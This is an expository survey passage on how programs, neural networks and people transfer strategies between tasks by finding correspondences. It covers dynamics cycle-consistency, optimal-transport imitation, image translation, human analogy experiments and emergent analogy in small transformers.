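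The average over 34 test scenarios was 27.38, and it was positive for every type of transfer. The program did very well when the two games differed only in their names. Kuhlmann and Stone's networks match exactly in this case, so it is the easiest test of a mapping. In other scenarios, the games had different numbers of objects, or the target combined elements of two source games. For these combinations, the program joined the strategies from the two source games and tried them in both orders.

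Transfer between different kinds of game brought much less benefit, mainly because the program mastered only one of the eight source games and had nothing to transfer from the other seven. The designers had altered these games so that source and target would share a strategy, but the changes made the source games harder to learn. One had a "fireball" scroll meant to resemble a grenade, but the program had no experiments for learning about limits in time and space. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the program could have transferred a strategy it had learned. Most of the predicate pairings between different kinds of game were also wrong, which is a separate reason to doubt that it could.

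### When a transferred strategy fails

The program treats every transferred strategy as provisional and records where it came from. If the strategy fails in the new game, the program removes it and sets a goal to learn that part by experiment. Because plans have several levels, the program can relearn one task and keep the rest. For example, if the hero's way of getting the amulet doesn't work, the program can still keep the plan for killing the snake.

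Transferring failures can also help. In earlier experiments, Hinrichs and Forbus had the program learn to feed a city in Freeciv, a strategy game, and then gave it a different city. The benefit of transfer depended heavily on which cities they chose until the program also carried over its record of bad decisions, such as farming the desert. With that record, its performance in the first game with the new city improved by 36%.

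Deleting a failed strategy is a crude remedy, because the strategy may be sound and the translation wrong. The program sometimes paired armour with a weapon when nothing in the two games distinguished them. Hinrichs and Forbus suggest that a better program would diagnose the faulty pairing and repair the mapping.

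## Learning a correspondence from unpaired experience

MASTER, the Mountain Car program, needed only records of what each action did, but it chose from a ready-made list of state and action pairings. No such list exists for a robot arm that an agent sees through a camera, because even a small colour picture contains nearly 200,000 numbers, none of which corresponds to the angle of a joint.

A neural network can map pictures to joint angles. Training one is straightforward if somebody has recorded the same moments in both forms, but such matched examples take a lot of work to collect, and for two robots with different bodies it isn't clear which moments match. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn from *unpaired* data, which are separate recordings from each task with no labels showing which moments correspond.

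### Dynamics cycle-consistency

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency*, start from two sets of records, each record holding a state, an action and the next state, written (x, a, x′) in the target task and (y, u, y′) in the source. In most of their tests the agent acted at random in both tasks, and nobody described the objects or relations in either.

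Their method trains three networks. G turns a target state into a source state, H turns a target action into a source action, and P turns a source action back into a target one. To reuse the source policy, the agent passes its current state through G, finds the action the source policy would take there, and passes that action through P. Ravindran's lifting uses the same order of steps.

An older technique, *cycle-consistency*, trained such networks for pictures. A second network, called a discriminator, learns to tell real source states from the ones G produces, while G learns to produce states that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. The technique also requires that an element translated to the other task and back return unchanged.

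A mapping can meet both requirements and still be wrong. Suppose the three-cell corridor and the three-cell shaft from before have no goals, and the agent moves at random and stays put when it runs into a wall. G could send the left cell to the middle of the shaft, the middle cell to the top and the right cell to the bottom. Random movement visits every cell equally often, so the discriminator cannot distinguish G's output from real shaft positions, and the mapping is reversible. But when the agent steps from the middle of the corridor to the right, G's output jumps from the top of the shaft to the bottom, which no single action in the shaft can do.

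Zhang and colleagues add a loss that penalizes this kind of error:

L = the average of |G(x′) − F(G(x), H(x, a))| over the target records

F is a *forward model*, a network that predicts the next source state from a source state and action. The loss compares two routes to the same place. One takes the real step in the target and then translates the result, and the other translates the state and action and then takes the step in the source. If the shaft's cells are numbered 1 to 3 from the bottom, the faulty map gives G(x′) = 1 for the step above, while F can return only 2 or 3, so the error is at least 1. The sensible map has no error anywhere. (Neither does the upside-down one, which pairs "right" with "down", so unpaired data may not settle the mapping.)

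If actions have deterministic outcomes, a loss of zero means that G and H meet the transition condition of an MDP homomorphism on the recorded data. The loss leaves out the reward condition, as MASTER did.

The method needs the forward model F because the source's real dynamics run in a simulator or on a physical robot, and training can't send error signals back through either. Zhang and colleagues train F on the source records first and then freeze it. If F kept learning alongside G, G could map every state to zero and F could always predict zero, which would give a perfect score. Even with F frozen, G and H can find invalid states and actions for which F gives matching predictions. The discriminators and the training schedule help prevent this. The schedule adjusts G for 5,000 steps while H and P stay fixed, then adjusts H and P while G stays fixed.

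The action maps also start from an informed guess. For two robots with the same body, H starts by matching each action with itself. For a robot with an extra leg, it starts by giving that leg the same commands as the nearest leg. Zhang and colleagues argue that this supplies no correspondence, because the starting guess failed completely when they used it alone. But it still steers the search away from most wrong pairings, so the tests don't show that the method could find the action map without it.

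### Simulated bodies and a real arm

In the simulated tests, the source policy moved to a new task without further training. Some target tasks kept the same body but gave the agent pictures instead of positions and speeds. Others changed the body. The last column gives the score of a policy trained directly on pictures for the first kind of task, and the source policy's score in its own task for the second.

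| Target task | Plain cycle-consistency | With dynamics | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah, from pictures | −119 | 1,504 | 3,689 |
| Finger spinning an object, from pictures | 0 | 341 | 765 |
| Arm reaching for a point, from pictures | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Cheetah with three legs instead of two | −43 | 2,471 | 6,270 |
| Swimmer with four limbs instead of three | 14 | 204 | 366 |

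Plain cycle-consistency did not work in any row of the results table, so the dynamics made the difference. But outside the reaching task, the transferred policies earned only about 40% to 55% of the comparison score. The gains were smaller when only the physics changed, such as the mass of the body. The cheetah policy scored 3,651 in the altered world without the learned action map and 3,997 with it, while a policy trained there scored 6,769. A trained policy had collected the data for these physics tests, so they don't show whether the method can learn from random behaviour.

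The researchers also filmed a real robot arm making random movements and collected 11,000 records, each containing a picture, a command and the next picture. The method learned to estimate the position of the arm's tip from these records and separate simulated data. Its average error was 0.025 on new random movements and 0.033 on smooth ones, compared with 0.18 and 0.21 for plain cycle-consistency. Commands meant the same thing on the real arm and in the simulator, so the experiment tested only the state map. No transferred policy controlled the real arm.

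Later researchers kept the idea and added constraints. *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* (2026) lists several, including that translation must also preserve the effects of actions, but argues that all these methods assume similar tasks and offer no performance guarantees. *Cross-Embodiment Robotic Manipulation Synthesis via Guided Demonstrations* (2025) uses two-way translation to link human movements with a robot's. *World Translation* (2026) translates learned features of a robot's dynamics instead of images, so that a simulator can supply information that may be missing from the robot's past observations.

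Some of the newest work again uses a few matched examples. *UMI-Bridge* (2026) trains a network to summarize what changes between video frames as a code for the action. A version trained only to predict the video predicted it best, but the error in recovering the real wrist movements from its codes was about three times that of the full method, which also learned from recorded actions. A code can therefore predict what happens next very well without identifying the action that caused it. Adding clips of people matched with clips of a hand-held gripper improved the correspondence further. *HARP-VLA* (2026), which transfers skills from human videos to robots, also mixes paired and unpaired recordings.

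### Matching the distances inside each task

In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) train a learner to imitate an expert without translating states between their tasks. The learner gets one recording of the expert in the source task and has to produce equivalent behavior with its own body. It can't subtract a state of one body from a state of the other, so it compares the distances between states in one task with those in the other.

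The comparison uses the *Gromov-Wasserstein distance*. Let m(e, l) be the share of weight that matches the expert's moment e with the learner's moment l, where a moment is a state together with an action. The squared distance is the smallest value, over all possible matchings, of

the sum of |d(e, e′) − d(l, l′)|² × m(e, l) × m(e′, l′)

over all pairs of expert moments and all pairs of learner moments. A good matching pairs moments that are far apart in one task with moments that are far apart in the other.

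Suppose the expert's three moments lie at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a track, and the learner's at heights 10, 12 and 13. If the moments are matched in order, the expert's gap of 1 is paired with the learner's gap of 2, and the expert's gap of 2 with the learner's gap of 1. With a third of the weight on each match, the sum is 4/9. If they are matched in reverse, 0 with 13, 1 with 12 and 3 with 10, all the gaps agree and the sum is zero.

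The learner tries an episode, finds the best matching between its moments and those in the expert's recording, and penalizes each of its own moments by that moment's share of the mismatch. An ordinary reinforcement learning method then reduces the penalty, and the cycle repeats. The learner has to practise in the target task, but it doesn't need the task's real reward.

Fickinger and colleagues prove a guarantee for tasks whose states and actions can be matched one-to-one while preserving distances, rewards, transition probabilities and starting states. These conditions are stricter than those of a homomorphism, which can merge states. If they hold, the policy closest to an optimal expert is *isometric* to an optimal policy in the target task, meaning that a distance-preserving map turns one into the other. Reflections also preserve distances, so the learner may end up with the mirror image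 of an optimal policy.

This happened when a two-legged walker imitated a cheetah and learned to move either forwards or backwards, depending on the random seed. Running the method several times finds the right version, but someone then has to judge which run is right. The other two tests went better. The learner found its way out of a mirrored maze, where every reflection of a good route is also good, and a cart learned to swing up a pole by imitating a pendulum.

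The method also depends on a sensible distance measure in each task. Fickinger and colleagues used straight-line distance throughout. The matching also ignores the order of events. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to a variant for cases where a few of the correct pairs are known.

Independent results have been poor. In *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the method barely learned on six robot tasks. On a hopping robot it scored 9.8, compared with 2,290 for their own method. The comparison was somewhat unfair because they gave the method a fixed set of recordings, whereas the original version collects a new episode in each cycle.

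Chu and colleagues instead give the learner one expert run and many poor ones in the target task. They estimate a reward from these runs and train the state and action maps so that the source task's value estimates agree with it. The mapping therefore depends on the goal, unlike in dynamics cycle-consistency. On a cheetah, combining knowledge from both tasks scored 4,171 on average, though with large differences between runs, while using either task's estimates alone scored about −2. On the hopper and a four-legged robot, using the target data alone did slightly better than the combination.

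### Translating the new task into the old one

If the controls work the same way in both tasks, an agent needs only the state map. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained a network to score 302 at Breakout and then made small changes to the game's image, such as adding a rectangle to the background. The score fell to 3 or less. Training the same network further on the altered game took at least as long as training a new one from scratch.

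They then trained a translator on unpaired pictures, with plain cycle-consistency, to turn each altered screen into an ordinary one. The original policy scored between 300 and 362 when it played from the translated screens. Training the translator took 100,000 frames of the altered game, while training the policy had taken 43 million. They used the altered game's scores only to choose among versions of the translator, by playing the game with each.

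Plain cycle-consistency works here because the two games are identical apart from some decoration. *Visual Analogies between Atari Games for Studying Transfer Learning in RL* tried it between different games, including Breakout, Pong and Tennis. The translated screens looked convincing, with balls and paddles in corresponding places, but they helped much less in play. Of three ways to use them, only training on translated source frames before starting the target game gave fairly consistent gains. The researchers also rotated the Pong screen by 90 degrees and paired "up" with "right" by hand, so the program never had to learn which actions correspond between Breakout and Pong. They trained the translator on images without actions, and the ball moves differently in Tennis than in Pong.

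Picture translation also fails when the target looks like part of the source. In *MAGIK*, Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) trained an agent in a small grid world to pick up a green ball and ignore a red one. The new task was to pick up the red ball. When they tried Gamrian and Goldberg's method, it left the red ball red, because scenes with only a red ball were already common in the source. The agent picked up the ball about 2 times in 10, the same as without any transfer.

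MAGIK handles this by separating what is in a scene from where it is. A network encodes each picture as a label, such as "only a red ball", and a code for the layout, and learns to redraw the picture from the two. To fetch a red ball, the agent encodes what it sees, changes the label to "only a green ball", redraws the scene and gives it to the old policy, which fetches green balls. The redrawn ball is in the same place as the real one, so the policy's actions lead the agent to pick up the red ball.

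The network learned from recordings of the source task, with labels on 600 pictures. When only a red ball was present, the agent fetched it 82% of the time. When there was also a green ball and only the red one was wanted, it took the red ball 90% of the time and never took the green one. The old policy did about as well after 10,000 more training steps in the new task. In a second test, a two-jointed arm that had learned to reach a blue target had to reach red, green or yellow ones. With 250 labels, it succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for the old policy.

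The researchers wrote the rules for changing labels themselves, so MAGIK applies a mapping but doesn't discover one. It also needs a fixed list of labels and can't handle an object that has no label on the list. *ASPECT*, by the same researchers, replaces the labels with written captions and has a language model choose the mapping.

For example, suppose an agent has learned to pick up a blue box and avoid a green ball, and must now pick up a yellow toy duck and avoid a blue box. The program sends the language model a caption of the current view and descriptions of both tasks. The model rewrites the caption so that the duck becomes a blue box and the blue box becomes a green ball, keeping all positions the same. A network redraws the scene to fit the new caption, and the old policy acts on the drawing.

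In this test the agent picked up the duck 8.4 times in 10 and the blue box 0.2 times. The old policy alone picked up the duck 2.8 times and the blue box 8.2 times. After 20,000 more training steps, it picked up the duck 5.6 times. In a grid world with an unfamiliar purple box, ASPECT raised successes from 0 to 9.4 in 10. Fully retrained policies usually did slightly better than ASPECT.

These results required more information than the agent's own view provided. The program wrote most captions by filling in a template with the exact type and position of each object. When a vision model wrote the captions instead, it received the same readings, and the researchers had other models correct its mistakes. The agent did about as well with these captions. The mapping was fairly easy to find because the two task descriptions had parallel wording ("pick" one thing and "avoid" another). The experiments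 mainly show that a network can turn a change of words into a picture that an old policy can use.

The researchers prove a bound on what errors in the redrawn picture can cost. If an exact mapping exists and every picture is within ε of the ideal one, the loss in value is at most

2 × L × Q × ε / (1 − γ)

where Q is the largest value of any action, γ is the discount factor, and L measures how sharply the policy's choices change as its input changes. L may well be large for policies trained on pixels. Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout player lost almost its whole score to one added rectangle, so a small error in a picture can be enough to change the action.

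### Learned maps and relational maps

DORA paired "right" with "up" after sampling the moves in Pong. Learned maps differ widely in what they need for the same job.

| Method | Experience or labels needed | Source of the action pairing |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | source games, a few moves in the target | compares the effects of moves |
| Dynamics cycle-consistency | usually 50,000 random runs in each task | learned from a starting guess |
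| Gromov-Wasserstein imitation | one expert run, practice in the target | learned by practice |
| Translation between Atari games | many pictures from both games | supplied by a person |
| MAGIK | source recordings, 250 to 600 labels | same controls in both tasks |
| ASPECT | captioned source pictures, captions in the target | same controls in both tasks |

The main advantage of a learned map is that nobody has to write a vocabulary for it. Doumas and colleagues' circuit for "more" and "less" can't easily describe how a three-legged cheetah should coordinate its joints, and SME would need somebody to name the relevant relations. A network can learn such a map from raw numbers, but it needs a large amount of data, and nobody can read the resulting map. Hinrichs and Forbus's program could delete one failed strategy and keep the rest, whereas a network doesn't store the match between "up" and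 "right" as a separate statement that someone could correct.

A relation such as "above" applies to positions the agent has never seen, but a network may be wrong outside its training data. In their second game, the car race Road Fighter, Gamrian and Goldberg trained a policy on the first level and translators for the next three, using pictures from the opening stretch of each level. Scores on the later levels rose from 0 to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050, while a good score was over 10,000. The translator drew cars of unfamiliar colours in red or left them out, so the agent dodged cars that were worth bonus points and crashed into others. It also turned a diagonal road into a rare picture from the start of level one. A translator is trained to produce pictures that look real, so it can produce a convincing scene even when its training data contains no suitable match.

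MAGIK's results also depended on how widely the agent had explored. When the recordings contained fewer random movements, the arm reached the new colours only about 13 to 17 times in 20. ASPECT sometimes failed to draw the substitute object and performed poorly on objects close to the camera.

Random behaviour is a problem for dynamics cycle-consistency because a cheetah that thrashes about never reaches the states of a cheetah running at full speed. Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a state map on matched examples. The map with the lowest error on randomly collected states was not the best one for the running policy, which reached states missing from the training data. Adding the dynamics loss improved the policy's score. An agent could also use this loss to detect when the map is unreliable, by comparing the translated result of each move with the forward model's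 prediction, but Zhang and colleagues used it only for training.

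## How people carry actions from one task to another

Most of the programs described so far had only one source task to draw on. People have many, and have to think of a suitable one before they can map it to the new task. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied both steps by giving people pairs of problems in which the actions correspond but the objects look different.

### Puzzles with matching moves

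In Missionaries and Cannibals, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank with any missionaries. In Jealous Husbands, three married couples cross in the same kind of boat, and no wife may be with other men unless her husband is there. Husbands correspond to missionaries and wives to cannibals, so sending two wives across corresponds to sending two cannibals across.

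Reed, Ernst and Banerji (1974) had people solve two puzzles, Jealous Husbands and Missionaries and Cannibals, one after the other. Solving the first puzzle helped with the second only when Jealous Husbands came first and the researchers explained which characters in one puzzle corresponded to which in the other. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) notes that most participants reported making little or no use of the first puzzle.

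The rules may explain why solving Jealous Husbands helps people with Missionaries and Cannibals more than the reverse. In any legal position of Jealous Husbands, every wife on a bank with men has her husband there, so the wives can't outnumber the husbands. The position is therefore still legal if the husbands become missionaries and the wives cannibals. But two missionaries and two cannibals may share a bank, while two husbands may not share one with two wives if one of the women is married to the absent third man. Someone who remembers a solution to Jealous Husbands can therefore use it unchanged, but going the other way they still have to work out which wife should travel with whom. Jealous Husbands is also the harder puzzle, so it may just give better practice.

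The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player moves one disc at a time, takes only the smallest disc on a peg, and never puts a disc on a smaller one. Hayes and Simon (1977) rewrote the puzzle as stories about three monsters of different sizes, each holding a globe. In one kind of story the monsters pass the globes around, and in the other each monster keeps its globe and changes the globe's size. The underlying moves are the same in the puzzle and both kinds of story.

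| Tower of Hanoi | Monsters pass globes | Monsters change globes |
|---|---|---|
| disc | globe | monster |
| peg | monster | size of globe |
| move a disc to another peg | pass a globe to another monster | change a globe to another size |

The stories had the same structure but differed in difficulty. People took about twice as long when the monsters changed the globes as when they passed them. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon later found versions that differed in difficulty by as much as 16 to 1, and the original discs and pegs were the easiest.

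Hayes and Simon found that practice on one version helped with another, but the benefit may take time to appear. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people practised on a problem about moving things and then worked on problems about changing sizes. Their practice made no difference on the first attempt at the new problem, but it helped by the third. What they said about the problems afterwards had no simple relation to how well they did. The delay may occur because people need some experience of the new moves before they can match them to the old ones, much as DORA had to sample the moves in Pong. The two monster stories are also easy to match wrongly, because the monsters play the part of the pegs in one and the discs in the other.

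Gick and Holyoak suggest that puzzles with many moves may strain memory too much for people to map them easily, though they caution that the studies differed in too many ways to compare directly. Their own experiments used a problem that depends on a single idea.

### The general and the doctor

In Karl Duncker's radiation problem, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. Gick and Holyoak first had students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the mines. The general divides the army and sends each group down a different road so that they all reach the fortress at once. The doctor can likewise aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at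 the same time.

The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays, and dividing the army to dividing the rays. The match is imperfect because the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would themselves destroy healthy tissue. The story also includes many roads, but the medical problem, as stated, doesn't include multiple paths to the tumour.

Students coped with these gaps when they could reread the story and knew that it might help. Of these students, 76% proposed rays from several directions, compared with 8% of students who had read no story. A weaker analogy helped less. In another version, the general divides the army in the same way to stage a parade that the whole country can see, and 49% of students who read it found the solution. The general's action was the same in both stories, but his purpose in the first was more like the doctor's.

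An analogy could also lead students to a bad solution. In another experiment, 24 of 45 students suggested that the general send small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of the 24 then proposed spreading the rays over time, compared with three of the other 21. The two actions correspond well, but spreading the rays over time doesn't help because they still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Gick and Holyoak had asked students for every idea, including ones they rejected, so some may have seen the flaw.

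### Failing to recall and failing to map

So far the students knew that the story was relevant. In the next experiment, Gick and Holyoak asked 27 students to memorize the story along with two unrelated ones, supposedly for a study of memory. The students then tried the radiation problem. Of those told that one of the stories might help, 92% found the solution, compared with 20% of those who were not told. Both groups had remembered about 33 of the story's 43 statements.

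Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain how giving people a hint separates two sources of failure. The hint points them to the earlier material but doesn't show how it corresponds to the new problem. If people do better with the hint, part of their difficulty was retrieving the earlier case. If they still fail, either they have forgotten the case or they cannot map it onto the new problem. When Gick and Holyoak left out the unrelated stories, 43% succeeded before the hint and 76% in total, so about a third of the students could use the story but had not thought to. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the experiment and found that people who read the story but got no hint did no better than people who had never read it.

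One remedy is to have people compare two examples. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, first used a single story and had people summarize it, or added a statement of the principle or a diagram, but none of this helped much. Giving people two stories worked better. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether reading the two stories was enough or people also had to compare them. The second story was about a fire chief whose helpers put out a blaze by throwing many buckets of water at it from all sides. Each row of the table describes a separate group of 15 to 35 people, and the second column of figures includes solutions found before the hint.

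| Before the radiation problem | Solved without a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| read one relevant and one unrelated story | 25% | 30% |
| read two relevant stories | 16% | 74% |
| compared two relevant stories | 47% | 68% |
| compared two, then did other work for 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
| compared two, then waited a week | 7% | 47% |

Comparing the stories roughly tripled the number of people who solved the problem without a hint, but it made no real difference to the total who solved it with or without one. Comparison therefore seems to have helped people notice that the stories applied, but not to map the solution onto the problem. The advantage disappeared after half an hour of unrelated work, although most people could still use the stories once they had the hint. Catrambone and Holyoak got unprompted transfer after a week, but only by using three stories, asking detailed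 questions about their common features and rewording the medical problem to stress what it shared with them. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) nevertheless call comparison the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer.

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus also found, in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, that the kind of similarity that brings an earlier case to mind is different from the kind that supports sound inferences. They describe a 1984 experiment in which Brian Ross taught people six principles of probability, each through a story, such as one about a drunk and his keys. A similar story in a new problem helped people if the problem needed the same principle, but hurt them if it needed a different one. People may therefore do the mapping correctly but start from an unsuitable case.

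### When look-alikes change roles

Even a suitable source can mislead people if it contains objects that look like those in the new task but play different roles. This is the cross-mapping problem that the spare key posed for SME. Gentner and Toupin (1985), in *Systematicity and Surface Similarity in the Development of Analogy*, tested it with children who watched a story acted out with toy characters and then re-enacted it with new ones. Gentner (1995) describes three conditions, in which the new characters resembled the ones they replaced, looked quite different, or, in the cross-mapped condition, resembled characters with other parts in the story. For example, a toy that looked like the original hero might play the villain.

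The cross-mapped condition was the hardest. Some children also heard a version of the story with a motive or moral that tied the events together. This helped children aged eight to ten keep the roles straight, even in the cross-mapped condition, but did little for the younger ones. Similarly, a higher-order statement in the worked example with the key let SME select the right action over the look-alike.

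Gentner and Rattermann (1991) describe a *relational shift* in development, in which young children attend mainly to what objects look like, while older children and adults attend mainly to the relations between them. The children who searched for a sticker in a row of three objects, described in the discussion of DORA, fit this pattern. But young children can use analogies when nothing misleads them. *Development of Analogical Problem-Solving Skill* (Holyoak, Junn and Billman, 1984) reports that even preschoolers solved a practical problem by analogy with a story when the mapping was simple and the story and the problem involved similar tools.

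Adults still sometimes match objects by appearance, even when they recall the right formula. Ross (1989) used probability word problems to separate the effects of the story from those of the objects in it. A similar story made people more likely to think of an earlier example, while the roles of the objects mattered when they applied it. If the example has mechanics choosing cars and the new problem has car owners choosing mechanics, people tend to put the number of mechanics in the same place in the formula, even though the mechanics are now being chosen.

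### Reusing the controls without the goal

In all these experiments, people read a description of the problem and knew what each action did. In a new video game, they have to discover both what the buttons do and which goals are worth reaching. A pianist who takes up the guitar can keep a familiar tune as the goal while learning new finger movements to produce it. But if people store the goal and the movements together, they would have to learn the tune again when they changed instruments.

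*Compositional clustering in task structure learning* (Franklin and Frank, 2018) presents two models of this choice. In both, an agent moves around a grid in a series of situations called contexts. In each context it has to learn the key mapping (which keys produce which movements) and where the reward is. Both models sort contexts into groups that share what the agent learned. After n contexts, the starting probability that a new one belongs to a group with m members is m/(n + α), and the probability that it needs a new group is α/(n + α), where α is a constant. For example, if three earlier contexts form a group of two and a group of one, and α = 1, the probabilities are 1/2 for the group of two, 1/4 for the group of one, and 1/4 for a new group. The agent then revises these probabilities as it sees what its actions do.

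The *joint* model sorts contexts into one set of groups, each with its own key mapping and goal. The *independent* model groups contexts separately by key mapping and by goal. Suppose an agent has met two contexts with key mapping 1 and goal A, and one with mapping 2 and goal B. In a new context, the agent's first few key presses show that mapping 2 applies. The joint model predicts goal B, because B came with that mapping. The independent model predicts goal A, because A has been the goal more often.

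Franklin and Frank compared these models with an agent that started from scratch in every context and another that learned which of the two strategies predicted rewards better. The table gives the average number of steps each agent needed.

| Relation between key mappings and goals | Starts afresh | Joint | Independent | Chooses between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 264 | 267 | 205 | 235 |
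| each mapping has its own goal | 526 | 384 | 442 | 418 |

The differences came mostly from finding the goal. An agent learned a lot about the controls from its first key press in a new context, but almost nothing about where the reward was.

Franklin and Frank (2020) then tested people online in *Generalizing to generalize*. Each person used the keyboard to move a circle around a six-by-six grid and tried to reach whichever labelled square earned money. The colour of the circle and squares identified the context. Starting and goal positions changed from trial to trial, so people could not succeed by repeating the same key presses.

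The first experiment used the three training contexts from the example. New contexts either kept each key mapping with its usual goal or switched the goals. The 129 participants chose the right goal more often when the pairing stayed the same, as the joint model predicts. The overall popularity of a goal made no difference.

In the second experiment, with 114 people, the most popular goals had occurred with both key mappings. People tended to try the goal that had been most common overall, whichever mapping applied, choosing it first 31% of the time when chance was 25%. The effect was small, but the joint model doesn't predict it. In the third experiment, with 115 people, the relation between mappings and goals was weaker than in the first but stronger than in the second, and people showed both effects. People reused goals in the last two experiments even though simulations showed that starting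 afresh would have earned more.

Franklin and Frank conclude that people can separate a goal from the controls used to reach it, and do so when past experience suggests the two are unrelated. They also raise the possibility that memory load explains the result. The second experiment had seven training contexts, compared with three in the first, and a heavier load might push people towards storing goals and mappings separately.

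The experiments provide weaker evidence about whether people reuse the controls themselves. If people store the controls separately, then when a key they expect to move them left doesn't, they should next try the key for left from the other mapping. Franklin and Frank looked for this in the data afterwards and found more of it in the second experiment than in the first, but the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. They had also chosen mappings that people could not work out from one another, for example by transferring one to the other hand, so participants could recognize controls they had already learned but could not infer new ones by analogy. The small study of people playing Breakout and Pong comes closer to testing such inference, but it didn't separate controls from goals.

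### Learning which analogies are worth keeping

Franklin and Frank's models learn from rewards but do not represent relations. Structure-mapping does use relations, but it favours a large shared structure whether or not that structure matters for success. *Reinforcement Learning with Analogical Similarity to Guide Schema Induction and Attention* (Foster and Jones, 2017) combines reward learning with structure-mapping in a model that learns tic-tac-toe.

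The model stores the positions it has encountered, each with an estimated value. To evaluate a possible move, it compares the resulting position with every stored one and scores the best structural match between them. The similarity is e raised to the power of that score, and the new position's value is the average of the stored values weighted by similarity. For example, suppose the model has stored only two positions. If a winning position worth 1 matches with a score of 3 and a losing position worth −1 matches with a score of 1, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the new position is worth about 0.76.

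After each move, the model compares its prediction with what happened and adjusts the stored values, making the largest changes to those that contributed most to the prediction. When comparing two positions makes the prediction much more accurate than usual, the model stores the structure they share, which Foster and Jones call a *schema*. An example is three Xs in a row along any side of the board, whatever the other squares contain. The model also gives more weight to stored items that predict well and drops those that predict poorly.

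Foster and Jones tested five versions, each over 50,000 games against itself, and scored them by how long they lasted against a perfect player. A version that compared positions only square by square learned extremely slowly, and one that compared relations learned faster. Adding schemas from randomly chosen comparisons didn't help further, but adding schemas from comparisons that had improved the predictions did, and learning which stored items to rely on brought a further improvement.

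These results support using reward to choose which analogies to keep, but the simulation made the analogies easy to find. The model searched only the eight ways to rotate or reflect the board, out of 362,880 ways to pair the squares of one board with those of another. It also assigned values to positions rather than moves, so it never had to match one action with another, although the same theory would let a player translate a winning move in one chess position into its counterpart in another. Foster and Jones don't present the model as an account of how people play tic-tac-toe, since people know the rules and can look several moves ahead.

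## Correspondences in transformers and language models

DORA can match "up" with "right" because its builders gave it a way to compare amounts and to keep roles separate from objects. Transformers have no such built-in parts. They learn to predict the next symbol in a sequence, so any skill at matching has to develop during training. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained very small transformers on an artificial task where they could watch this skill develop.

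### Two sets with the same relations

The task has two sets of ten entities, all meaningless symbols. The researchers gave every ordered pair of entities in the first set a randomly chosen relation label, then copied the pattern onto the second set. If relation 417 leads from entity A to entity B, it also leads from A's counterpart A′ to B's counterpart B′.

Some training examples were single facts, such as "A, 417, B". Others were two-step facts, such as "A, 417, 52, C", where 417 leads from A to B and 52 leads from B to C. The rest were correspondences, such as "A, f, A′", where the symbol f always means "the counterpart of". The researchers held back a tenth of the two-step facts and a tenth of the correspondences for testing. The network can complete an unseen two-step fact by chaining two single facts from training, but to complete an unseen correspondence it has to use the fact that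 the two entities have the same relations to the rest of their sets.

The network learned its training examples first, then the unseen two-step facts, and only later the unseen counterparts.

The network probably did not find the missing answer by elimination, although this is possible in principle with ten entities in each set, where a tenth of the correspondences is a single pair. The skill also appeared with 100 entities, and it did not appear when the researchers removed many of the single facts, which a network working by elimination would not need.

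### What stops the network from learning it

| Change to the training | Two-step facts | Counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 relation labels instead of 10,000 | learned | not learned |
| 1,000 relation labels | learned | learned, then lost |
| 90% of correspondences held back | learned | not learned |
| many single facts removed | learned | not learned |
| weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 instead of none | learned | learned sooner |
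| weight decay of 1 | learned | not learned |
| half the usual width (64) | learned | almost never learned |

*Weight decay* shrinks a network's weights a little at every training step, which discourages memorizing. Minegishi and colleagues conclude from the two weight-decay rows that less memorizing is not enough to produce analogy. Larger networks didn't reliably do better either. Networks of width 128 and 256 were the most likely to learn the counterparts, and a width of 512 made it harder. Deeper networks also did worse at first, but they recovered when the researchers adjusted the learning rate, so the training settings had caused that failure.

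Minegishi and colleagues explain the need for many relation labels by saying that relations distinguish the entities. There may also be a simpler reason. Ten entities form 90 ordered pairs, so with 10,000 labels to draw from, nearly every label occurs just once in each set, and a single shared label is enough to show which pair matches which. With 100 labels, many occur on several pairs, as do most relations in real analogies. "Enables" occurred twice in the task with the key and twice in the task with the plank, so SME had to look at how the statements fitted together, which is harder than the network's usual task.

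With 1,000 labels, the network learned to name counterparts, then gradually lost the ability while it kept fitting its training examples more closely. Randomly changing some of the copied labels, so that the two sets no longer matched exactly, also made the network worse, and its performance fell further as the researchers changed more labels.

### One added vector

A transformer represents each symbol as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, which one can picture as a point in space. Before training, the points for the two sets of symbols are scattered. By the time the network can predict counterparts that were not in its training data, the points for the two sets form matching shapes.

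Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Three entities of the first set lie at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), and their counterparts lie at (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 3). Each counterpart is one step right and one step up from its partner. If the network learns the first two correspondences, the symbol f can take on the value (1, 1). Adding that to (0, 2) gives (1, 3), the right answer for a pair the network was not trained on. This works only because the single facts have already put the third counterpart in the right place relative to the other two counterparts.

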